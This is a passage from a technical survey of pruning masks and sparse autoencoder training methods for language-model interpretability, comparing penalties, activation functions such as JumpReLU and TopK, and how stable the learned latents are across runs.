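In 2019, learned gates did not seem worth using. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) reported more than 4,000 experiments on ResNet-50 and a translation transformer. It compared gradual magnitude pruning with hard concrete gates and with variational dropout, which learns how much noise each weight can tolerate and removes the noisiest weights. On the transformer, the learned methods were slightly ahead at low and medium sparsity, but magnitude pruning did better at high sparsity and trained faster.

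Gale and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with hard concrete gates hundreds of times, but the runs either removed no weights or ended with accuracy near chance. Variational dropout at first matched or beat magnitude pruning. They then changed magnitude pruning to leave the first layer unpruned, prune the last layer less and train for longer. With these changes, magnitude pruning did better at all but the highest sparsities, and it reached 76.5% accuracy with 80% of the weights removed.

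They also looked at where the surviving weights were. In the transformer at 90% sparsity, magnitude pruning removed the same share of weights from every layer because they had configured it that way. Both learned methods kept more weights in the embeddings and feed-forward layers, and fewer in the layers that compute attention queries and values. So the methods selected different structures at equal sparsity, but the learned layouts did not make the networks more accurate.

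Later results support part of this verdict. Savarese and colleagues also found that hard concrete gates performed much worse on image networks, though researchers have since tried them again in transformers trained with mostly zero weights. The case against learned masks in general is weaker. On ResNet-50 at 98% sparsity, the annealed sigmoid mask reached 70.0% accuracy and gradual magnitude pruning reached 57.9%, though Savarese and colleagues warn that training schedules differed between methods.

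For large language models, schedules based on a simple score remain competitive. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses Zhu and Gupta's cubic schedule but ranks each weight by its square times a running average of its squared gradient, which Adam already stores. A weight of 0.1 with an average of 4 then ranks above a weight of 0.3 with an average of 0.1. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, pruned this way to 99% sparsity, reached a perplexity of 19.7 (lower is better, and the full model scores 5.5). Removing the smallest weights all at once and retraining for the same time gave 50.4. That baseline lacked both the gradual schedule and the new score, so the gap does not show how much each contributed.

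### Whether the surviving mask is special

Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis (2018) is that some mask on a large network selects a sparse subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that can match the full network's performance when trained alone from its original starting weights. They search for this mask with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains the network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats.

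Gale and colleagues could not reproduce this on ResNet-50 or the transformer. They retrained networks with a learned mask, starting from either the original initial weights or new random ones, but these never matched networks that had learned the mask and weights together, and the gap grew with sparsity. Frankle and others later found that retraining does succeed at this scale if it starts from weights saved early in training instead of the initial weights. Savarese and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 this way with their learned masks and reached 67.9% accuracy at 98% sparsity, about two points less than when they kept the trained weights and fine-tuned them.

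A network can have more than one winning ticket. For ResNet-20, iterative magnitude pruning found a subnetwork with 20.9% of the weights that matched the full network, and the annealed mask found one with 12.3%. Even a random mask can work well. In the ResNet-50 table, it beats spred at 80% sparsity and comes within about three points of AC/DC at 90%.

*Cyclical Pruning* prunes a network, lets the removed weights grow back and prunes again, which directly shows how much a mask can change. After five cycles on ResNet-20 at 99% sparsity, the mask shared about 59% of its connections with the first one, far more than the 1% expected by chance. Replacing the other four in ten or so improved accuracy, which rose from 62.7% to 67.6% over the five cycles but reached only 64.1% when the first mask was kept fixed for the same number of cycles.

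That comparison follows a single network through training. There is much less evidence comparing masks across separate runs or pruning methods, because researchers usually rank masks by accuracy, which does not show whether two masks keep the same connections. Masks from different seeds are also hard to compare because hidden units are interchangeable, so two equivalent masks can look very different until someone matches their units.

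### Masks over random weights

A network can learn through its mask alone, without any training of its weights. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, applied masks to networks whose weights were still at their random starting values. The masked networks reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits and 41% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, where guessing gives about 10%. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, trained a score for each weight with a straight-through estimator and kept the highest-scoring weights. They found a subnetwork of a large random network that matched a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet.

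This works because there are so many possible masks. Suppose the task needs a connection of strength 0.5, and the network has five parallel connections with random weights of 0.83, 0.36, 0.09, −0.27 and −0.41. Keeping 0.83, 0.09 and −0.41 gives a total of 0.51, and so does keeping all five weights except 0.09. These are two of only 32 possible masks, and a real layer has vastly more.

These results complicate the use of masks to study trained networks. *Break It Down* (2023) freezes a trained model and applies Savarese and colleagues' annealed mask to reveal its internal structure. But if a mask can make random weights perform a task, finding a masked part of a trained model that performs it is weak evidence that the model had a separate part for that purpose. A useful control is to train a mask the same way on a randomly initialized copy of the model. The original result should count as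 evidence only if the masked copy does much worse.

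## Sparse autoencoders: from the L1 penalty to a learned hard threshold

A sparse autoencoder represents a language model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It selects these directions separately for each input, whereas a pruning mask makes one selection for the whole network. Researchers first relaxed the choice of directions with an L1 penalty and then tried sharper penalties. They now often give each direction its own hard threshold and train the thresholds with a surrogate gradient.

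### The autoencoder and its latents

Let x be a vector of n activations from one point in a language model. The autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line, the encoder, turns x into M numbers that are zero or positive, where M is much larger than n. The second, the decoder, uses them to build a reconstruction x̂. Each latent i has a row of W_enc, which detects it, and a column dᵢ of W_dec, which is its direction in the dictionary. The number fᵢ is the latent's activation, and the value that goes into σ is its pre-activation. In the original design, σ is a ReLU. Training minimizes

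‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S is a sparsity penalty.

The penalty is needed because there are many ways to build the same vector from a large dictionary. Suppose n is 2 and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or 2 times the third. Using only the third direction reduces the L0 of the coefficients from 2 to 1 and their L1 norm from 2.8 to 2, so both penalties favor it.

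Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one concept. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) give the example of the word "Canada", whose activations might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". If each latent does stand for one concept, a researcher can read off which concepts are active, add a latent's direction to the activations to steer the model, or use latents as the parts of a circuit. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 autoencoders, with over 30 million latents in total, for Google's Gemma 2 models. The applications they hope for include detecting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behavior and preventing deception by AI agents.

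### Shrinkage and false positives

The L1 penalty shrinks activations as it shrinks regression coefficients. In the example, the third latent's activation f minimizes (2 − f)² + λf, so f = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, f is 1.8 instead of 2, and the reconstruction is 10% too short. An L0 penalty of the same strength would leave f at 2.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) measure shrinkage with a number γ, chosen so that dividing all the reconstructions by γ brings them as close as possible to the original activations. It is 0.9 in the example and 1 when there is no shrinkage. They found that γ was about 0.98 for autoencoders trained on a chess-playing model and 0.80 for ones trained on an Othello-playing model.

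Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder column halves its activation but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Most training procedures therefore fix the length of each column dᵢ at 1, or multiply each activation by the length of its column before adding up the penalty.

The ReLU causes a separate problem because the same bias sets both the cut-off and the amount subtracted from everything above it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy model. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is 3 when its concept is strongly present and 0.5 when the concept is absent, because other directions overlap slightly with its own. A ReLU passes both values, so the latent fires even when the concept is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.5 removes this false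 positive but reduces the true activation to 2.5. Scaling up by 1.2 restores 2.5 to 3, but then a weaker true activation of 1.5 comes out as 1.2.

Gated autoencoders use one pre-activation to determine whether a latent fires and another to set how strongly it fires. If the two share weights up to a scale factor, this is equivalent to a single pre-activation with a threshold. Training still uses an L1 penalty, applied to the gate, and an extra reconstruction term. According to Karvonen and colleagues, each forward pass takes 50% more computation.

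### A penalty that levels off

Another remedy is to keep the ReLU and change the penalty. Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues (2024) tested the penalty (A/B) tanh(Bf) for an activation f, and reported the test in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic. The penalty's slope is A at zero, as with L1, but falls quickly as f grows. With B = 4, the slope is 0.86A at f = 0.1 and about 0.001A at f = 1. The penalty therefore pushes weak activations towards zero almost as strongly as L1 does, but barely shrinks strong ones.

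At a given L0, the reconstructions preserved more of the language model's performance than those from L1 autoencoders, often by a wide margin. But the features were "much harder to interpret". The team traced this to more latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Changing A and B over a wide range did not fix the problem, nor did small changes to the architecture.

Jermyn and colleagues had no firm explanation. One idea was that L1 keeps latents from activating often precisely because it penalizes strong activations. In its simplest form, this idea implies that a strong enough tanh penalty should also eliminate the frequent latents, but it did not. Anthropic set the method aside. The result is a clear reason for caution about sharper relaxations. The tanh penalty is closer to L0 than L1 is and scored better on both sparsity and reconstruction, but its latents were less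 useful for interpretation.

### Lowering p during training

Karvonen and colleagues introduced *p*-annealing, which moves the penalty gradually from L1 toward L0. The penalty is λ Σfᵢᵖ. Training starts with p = 1, the ordinary L1 penalty, and after 10,000 steps p begins to fall steadily to 0.2. In early experiments that used a low p from the start, training was more likely to get stuck in poor local minima, a common problem with non-convex penalties. Starting with L1 is meant to bring the autoencoder close to a good solution before p falls.

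Because changing p also changes the size of the penalty, the method adjusts λ at every step to keep the total penalty on recent batches constant. Suppose two latents are active, at 4 and 0.25. Their penalty is 4.25λ at p = 1 and (4^0.2 + 0.25^0.2)λ ≈ 2.08λ at p = 0.2, so λ has to roughly double. At p = 1, the penalty pulls both activations toward zero with strength λ. At p = 0.2, after the adjustment, the pull is 0.13 times the original λ on the strong activation and 1.24 times on the weak one. Unlike tanh, this penalty gets steeper as an activation approaches zero.

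Board games provided a test with many known features. The two language models had learned chess and Othello from lists of moves alone, but earlier work had shown that they track the position of the pieces internally. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and used properties such as "there is a knight on f3" to compute two scores, coverage and board reconstruction. Both use F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Coverage is the average F1 of the single latents that best detect each property. Board reconstruction is the F1 for predicting the whole position from latents that are at least 95% precise for some property. The table shows the best scores for the position of the pieces.

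| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear classifiers trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The second row is the same kind of control that is needed for masks, and it shows that the autoencoders mostly reflect what the model has learned. But the labeled classifiers show that much of the information in the activations never ends up in a single latent.

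*p*-annealing consistently beat a constant L1 penalty and matched gated autoencoders closely in coverage. It also reduced shrinkage about as much as they did, without the extra computation, although gated autoencoders preserved more of the chess model's performance in some comparisons. The coverage scores depend on which properties the researchers chose to look for, so a latent that tracks something else does not raise them.

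The method can also leave latents unused. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested it on Pythia 160M, a small language model, with 4,096 latents and three seeds. With *p*-annealing alone, about 27% of the latents never fired. The paper reports about 20% dead latents for ordinary ReLU autoencoders of this size, so *p*-annealing was probably somewhat worse. This is consistent with the fact that *p*-annealing pushes weak activations toward zero more strongly, because a ReLU latent that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient to reactivate it.

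Their remedy, aligned training, constrains the encoder instead of changing the penalty. A single latent can reconstruct its own direction exactly only if its encoder row has an inner product of 1 with its decoder column. Aligned training enforces this by adding the right multiple of the column to a freely trained row. For a column of (1, 0) and a free row of (0.2, 0.5), it adds 0.8 times the column, giving (1, 0.5). Combining aligned training with *p*-annealing reduced dead latents to almost none and improved the variance explained at most sparsity levels, though *p*-annealing alone preserved the language model's performance slightly better when very few latents were active.

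### JumpReLU and the slope of the expected loss

Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave up the smooth penalty and trained the hard threshold directly. Their activation function, JumpReLU, is

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise.

Each latent has its own positive threshold θ. In the earlier toy example, θ = 1 removes the false positive at 0.5 and leaves 3 and 1.5 unchanged. The penalty is λ times L0, the number of latents that fire.

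The derivative of this loss with respect to θ is zero, as with every hard threshold. If θ rises by a tiny amount δ, there is probably no pre-activation between θ and θ + δ in any particular batch of data, so the same latents fire as before and neither the reconstruction nor the penalty changes.

Over the whole distribution of data, though, some inputs do lie in that gap. If p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at the threshold, the fraction of such inputs is about p(θ)δ. Each of them loses the latent, which saves λ. It also changes the reconstruction error. If r is the error without this latent, the increase from switching it off is

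J = ‖r‖² − ‖r − θd‖² = 2θ(d · r) − θ²‖d‖².

The slope of the expected loss is therefore

(average of J for inputs at the threshold − λ) · p(θ).

When the derivative with respect to θ is positive, activations just above the threshold reduce the error by more than the penalty λ they add, and gradient descent lowers θ to keep more of them. When it is negative, θ rises. At a minimum of the loss, the error reduction J from an activation right at the threshold equals λ. If d has length 1 and r is exactly θd, then J = θ² and the threshold settles at √λ. The L0 penalty implies the same rule, since keeping an activation of size m removes m² of error and adds λ to the penalty.

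The expected loss is smooth because it averages over varied data. Hard concrete gates also make L0 trainable by averaging over random outcomes, but the randomness comes from noise added to the gates.

### Estimating the slope from nearby samples

Computing this slope exactly would require the density at a single point, which no finite sample provides. The usual statistical solution, kernel density estimation, counts the samples in a small window around the point. With N samples and a window of width ε, called the bandwidth, the estimate is

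(1/(Nε)) × the sum of (J − λ) over samples whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of θ.

Suppose there are 1,000 samples, the bandwidth is 0.1, and 40 pre-activations fall in the window. The estimated density is 40/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.4. If J averages 0.03 for those 40 and λ is 0.02, the slope is (0.03 − 0.02) × 0.4 = 0.004, so the threshold should fall slightly.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues get this estimate from a surrogate gradient. In the backward pass, they set the derivative with respect to θ to −1/ε for the step function and −θ/ε for JumpReLU inside the window, and to 0 for both outside it. They prove that ordinary backpropagation then produces the density estimate above. So, unlike the −2 in the first straight-through example, the surrogate approximates a true gradient, that of the expected loss.

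A wide bandwidth can bias the estimate because the window includes samples far from the threshold, for which J may be quite different, while a narrow one makes the estimate noisy because the window contains too few samples. With the same density of 0.4 and a bandwidth of 0.001, a batch of 1,000 has on average 0.4 samples in the window. About two batches in three have none and give no signal. A batch with exactly one typical sample gives a slope of 0.01, which is two and a half times too large, though the average over many batches is still 0.004.

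The paper used a bandwidth of 0.001, with batches of 4,096 and activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1. In the online discussion *JumpReLU SAEs early access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, one of the developers acknowledged that hardly any activations fall in the window at a given step. The explanation given there is that each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out. Larger batches and momentum did not help much. Whether the window was rectangular, triangular or Gaussian also made little difference in the paper's tests.

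Only the thresholds receive the surrogate gradient, so the L0 penalty doesn't directly affect the encoder and decoder weights. These are trained only on the reconstruction error, much as in a top-k autoencoder. According to the same discussion, passing surrogate gradients to the other parameters worked less well, as did replacing L0 with L1.

At equal sparsity, JumpReLU autoencoders with 131,000 latents preserved the performance of Gemma 2 9B better than gated ones did, and as well as or slightly better than top-k ones. Five people rated 405 latents without knowing which method had produced them, and judged the three kinds about equally interpretable. JumpReLU produced more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the gated design did, just as the tanh penalty had produced more of them than L1. These high-frequency latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than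 0.06% of the dictionary, or about 80 latents.

### Anthropic's recipe

Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how Anthropic adapted JumpReLU. They keep the activation function and its surrogate gradient for the threshold, but bring back the tanh penalty in place of L0:

λ Σ tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖).

For a latent with a direction of length 1, this term is 0.38 at an activation of 0.1 and 0.999 at an activation of 1, so the penalty is close to a count of the clearly active latents. Unlike a true count, it has a nonzero gradient. That gradient reaches the thresholds through the surrogate and the decoder through ‖dᵢ‖. It also reaches the encoder weights and biases of every latent that fires, because JumpReLU has a slope of 1 above the threshold. In the original version, a latent that fires too often can become rarer only through a higher threshold or through changes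 that also improve reconstruction.

The recipe differs in several other ways:

- the bandwidth is 2, with activations scaled to an average length of √n;
- λ rises steadily from zero over the whole of training, where the original version stopped raising it after 10,000 steps;
- a very small extra penalty on latents that do not fire helps to prevent dead ones;
- the initial biases let about 10,000 latents fire on each input, so that most of them get some training early on.

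The two bandwidths are closer than they look. For a model with n = 2,500, the average length is 50, so a bandwidth of 2 corresponds to roughly 0.04 on the original scale. That is still about 40 times wider than the other bandwidth and, using the earlier figures, would put 16 samples in the window instead of 0.4.

Conerly and colleagues offer these settings as a starting point and did not test most of them separately. The recipe seems much easier to use than the original. With the original settings, L0 can stay high for about the first billion tokens, almost regardless of λ, whereas L0 responds to λ much sooner with Anthropic's. This is informal experience, and too many settings differ to identify the cause, though the bandwidth is a plausible candidate. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the original procedure but raised the bandwidth and the initial threshold to 1. The procedure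 then worked well on their synthetic data, with few dead latents.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested Anthropic's version on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ. One likely reason is that once the latents match the true features, few pre-activations lie between the values for "absent" and "present", so moving a threshold through that gap changes very little.

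Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch and so applies roughly the same cut-off to every latent. On Gemma 2 2B, the two did about equally well when few latents were active. When many were active, JumpReLU did much better on tests of how well a handful of latents can predict a property of the text. They suspect that JumpReLU's separate thresholds help because no single cut-off suits every latent.

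### Bandwidth, noise and the number of active latents

Lieberum and colleagues found that when JumpReLU's bandwidth is too small, the gradient estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and too many latents fire. When it is too large, the autoencoder is sparse but reconstructs less accurately. They settled on 0.001 after trying several values across layers. A single value may not suit every latent, since some have many pre-activations near the threshold and others almost none, but nobody has found a reliable way to adapt the bandwidth during training.

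Thresholds can also need a very different learning rate from the other parameters. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes trying JumpReLU in an adapter that steers a language model through sparse features. The thresholds began to train only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the main weights could tolerate. With limited tuning, JumpReLU did no better than an L1 penalty.

λ controls L0 only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values to reach the sparsity they want. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest the alternative penalty λ(L0/T − 1)², where T is the target L0. This penalty grows as L0 moves away from T in either direction, so training raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. The same surrogate gradient works unchanged.

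*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar penalty for the newer Gemma 3 models, still with a bandwidth of 0.001. It adds a second penalty on latents that fire too often, which is possible because a latent's frequency is the average of its step function over a batch. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports that this prevented high-frequency latents. Such latents had led Anthropic to abandon its first tanh autoencoders.

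A sparsity target may not be met if the pre-activations are noisy. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) used autoencoders with 2,048 latents and a target of 256 active, and added random noise to the pre-activations before the threshold. The noise level was trainable, and the table lists its starting value.

| Starting noise level | Active latents | Variance explained |
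|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 122 | 34% |
| 0.37 | 203 | 47% |
| 0.22 | 331 | 63% |
| 0.14 | 268 | 71% |
| No noise | 270 | 92% |

Baker and Li attribute the low counts in the first two rows to noise that pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At a noise level of 0.22, the count instead exceeded the target. Top-k autoencoders kept exactly 256 latents at every noise level, but the noise changed which ones they kept. At the highest level, two passes over the same input selected sets that overlapped barely more than they would by chance.

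Changes in the number of active latents also distort comparisons. Across all the noise levels tested, JumpReLU autoencoders that selected more consistent sets of latents reconstructed better, with a correlation of 0.96. But among runs with 240 to 320 active latents, the correlation was −0.55. The apparent benefit of stable selection came entirely from three runs with the wrong sparsity.

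## Sparse autoencoders: which features different activation functions find

With L1, tanh and L0 penalties, training determines the number of active latents. The other common approach fixes that number in advance and uses no penalty. Researchers have trained both kinds of autoencoder on the same activations and compared how reproducible their latents are. On artificial data, they have also compared the latents with the true features.

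### TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest activations for each input. BatchTopK keeps the k × B largest activations across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two inputs, with activations (5, 4, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 0.5, 0). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first input and 2 and 1 for the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 for the first input and 2 for the second, because these are the four largest activations in the batch. After training, researchers replace the batch-wide selection with a fixed cut-off, so the result for one input no longer depends on the others in the batch.

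A TopK autoencoder can be trained on reconstruction error alone, so no penalty shrinks the activations that survive, and the researcher sets L0 directly by choosing k. However, a latent that never reaches the top k can stay unused. Most TopK training therefore adds an auxiliary loss that trains inactive latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

### Agreement between seeds

Latents have no natural order, so comparing two autoencoders requires first pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this definition, 30% of latents were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for Pythia 160M with a dictionary of about 33,000 latents. Even with nine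 seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight runs. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with a larger dictionary or a larger k.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so a single run can evidently miss features that a person would recognize. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatically written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with an average of 0.72. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

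Paulo and Belrose had observed that L1 is more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues quantified this using one layer of GPT-2 and 16,384 latents per autoencoder. They call a latent stable if a similar direction appears in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
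| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active latents, L1 is far more stable than TopK but reconstructs less well, so perhaps it learns only the features that are easy to find. Comparing rows of the table with similar explained variance gives a rough check. L1 with 91 active latents and TopK with 32 explain about the same variance, and L1 is still more stable, even though having more active latents goes with lower stability within each design. JumpReLU with 93 and TopK with 80 explain exactly the same variance, and JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents. Reconstruction quality therefore can't fully explain the difference in stability.

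The random seed clearly matters more for some designs than for others. But the figures only compare runs of the same design, so they don't show which features, if any, L1 finds and TopK misses.

### Shared subspaces and crowded neighbors

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders to study the unstable latents. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations but only 11% of those for stable latents. Removing some of the unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing a quarter as many stable ones. With longer training, the share of unstable latents fell, then leveled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

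One explanation is that many unstable latents reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a group of concepts varies within a plane. One run might cover the plane with directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane with at most two positive activations. But each direction is 60° from the nearest direction in the other run, a cosine of 0.5, so all three latents in each run would count as unstable even though both runs found the same plane.

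In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic version, 80 features pointed in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 lay in a shared plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared about a quarter of the time. The evidence for GPT-2 is less clear-cut. The directions of the unstable latents effectively occupy 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. That is still more than 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction. The stronger evidence is that the main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run describe the unstable latents in another run almost as well as the other run's own main dimensions do. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

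In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents in crowded parts of the dictionary tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, because many similar directions should leave room for different choices. They trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds, and measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. When they compared a stable latent with an unstable one, the stable latent was more crowded in 82% of pairs but fired more often in only 61%.

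Lim and colleagues compared when matched latents fired, to check that crowded latents did not appear to recur merely because some direction always lies nearby. The median correlation between the matched latents' activations was 0.90, and it was 0.95 in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary. The next-closest direction in the other run had almost no correlation with the original latent. The matches are therefore real, and Lim and colleagues treat this as evidence against a shared-subspace explanation of their result. However, they tested latents that did recur, while the subspace explanation is mainly about latents that did not. The two findings can both be true, as in the plane example, where the directions within each run are 120° apart and so are both isolated and unstable.

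All three studies fed the data to every run in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes latents easier to match, so agreement between fully independent runs may be lower.

Agreement between runs helps rule out latents that don't reflect anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic explanations could still score well. But runs can also agree because the objective pushes them all toward the same wrong answer, as the lasso does when variables are correlated, so the high stability of L1 autoencoders doesn't show that their latents are correct.

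### What each activation function can separate

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that the activation function limits which concepts a latent can represent. It describes each function as a projection, which replaces the vector of pre-activations with the nearest point in an allowed set. ReLU's set contains every vector with no negative entries, and TopK's contains only those of them with at most k nonzero entries. The pre-activations (3, 1, −2) become (3, 1, 0) under ReLU and (3, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto vectors of zeros and ones, which supplies its on/off step.

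The allowed set affects the shape of the region in which each latent fires. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cut-off, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A latent of either kind can therefore fire on one concept alone only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. For example, if three concepts form clusters at −3, 1 and 3 on a line, any cut-off that includes the cluster at 1 also includes one of the others.

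A TopK latent fires when its pre-activation is among the k largest, so the region of inputs that activate it depends on the other latents. Hindupur and colleagues show that these regions are unions of pyramid-like cones. TopK therefore suits concepts that point in different directions, even when no flat boundary separates them. But it also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

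They tested both predictions on artificial data. In the first experiment, the concepts were clusters of points in two dimensions, some of them close to the origin and surrounded by other clusters. They measured the F1 of each concept's best latents. ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it could not. TopK scored about the same on both clusters, but not very high on either.

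In the second experiment, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, with similar total variance. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions in that cluster, so a k large enough for the largest cluster would be about twenty times what the smallest one needs. ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents for the larger clusters and explained over 80% of the variance in nearly all clusters across the settings tested. The experiment did not include BatchTopK, which should be less affected because it lets the number of latents vary.

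Hindupur and colleagues also designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, to handle both properties. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a point in the space of activations, and the latents' activations are

f = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²).

Sparsemax projects its input onto the set of vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. It gives positive values to latents whose prototypes are near x and exactly zero to the rest, and the number of nonzero values can vary. SpaDE's best latents had an F1 of 1 for both clusters in the first experiment. SpaDE also produced the most specialized latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten object classes in an image model.

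These results show that the choice of activation function can determine which concepts an autoencoder isolates. They are weaker evidence about language models, because every input in these experiments belonged to exactly one concept cluster, whereas a language model's activations for "Canada" may combine several concepts. The artificial tests also have the properties that SpaDE was built to handle.

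*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) later compared eight autoencoder designs on the Othello-playing model. It tried to detect illegal moves from how far the model's activations shift between one move and the next. With the raw activations, an illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time. Only some of the designs improved on this, and the gated design did best at about 75%, ahead of SpaDE. The designs evidently preserve different information, though this test does not show which latents are responsible.

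### Feature starvation

Correlated dictionary directions also make L1 autoencoders harder to train, according to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026). For a fixed dictionary, finding the best L1 activations for an input is a lasso problem. The encoder has to approximate the solution in one pass, with a single linear layer and a ReLU.

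When two active latents have nearly parallel directions, a small change in the input can change their ideal activations much more. If the directions have a cosine of 0.99, moving the input by 0.01 can raise one ideal activation by 0.07 and lower the other by the same amount. If the directions were perpendicular, neither would change by more than 0.01. A simple encoder cannot follow such abrupt changes well, and some latents end up with negative pre-activations on every input and stay dead. Chaudhry and colleagues call this feature starvation.

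The instability here concerns how the ideal activations respond to a small change in the input while the dictionary stays fixed. This is separate from disagreement between seeds, so L1 autoencoders can have this problem and still learn similar dictionaries on every run.

The proposed remedy, the adaptive elastic net, adds a penalty on the squared activations, which makes the ideal activations less sensitive to small changes. It also gives each latent its own L1 penalty based on its recent average activity, much as reweighted L1 does for regression coefficients. A latent that is a hundredth as active as the most active ones gets ten times the penalty. Because this could kill latents that are slow to become active, the method starts with equal penalties and phases in the differences. The table compares the adaptive elastic net with TopK at similar sparsity.

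| Model | Active latents | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | About 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M | About 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 51% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 66% | 47% |

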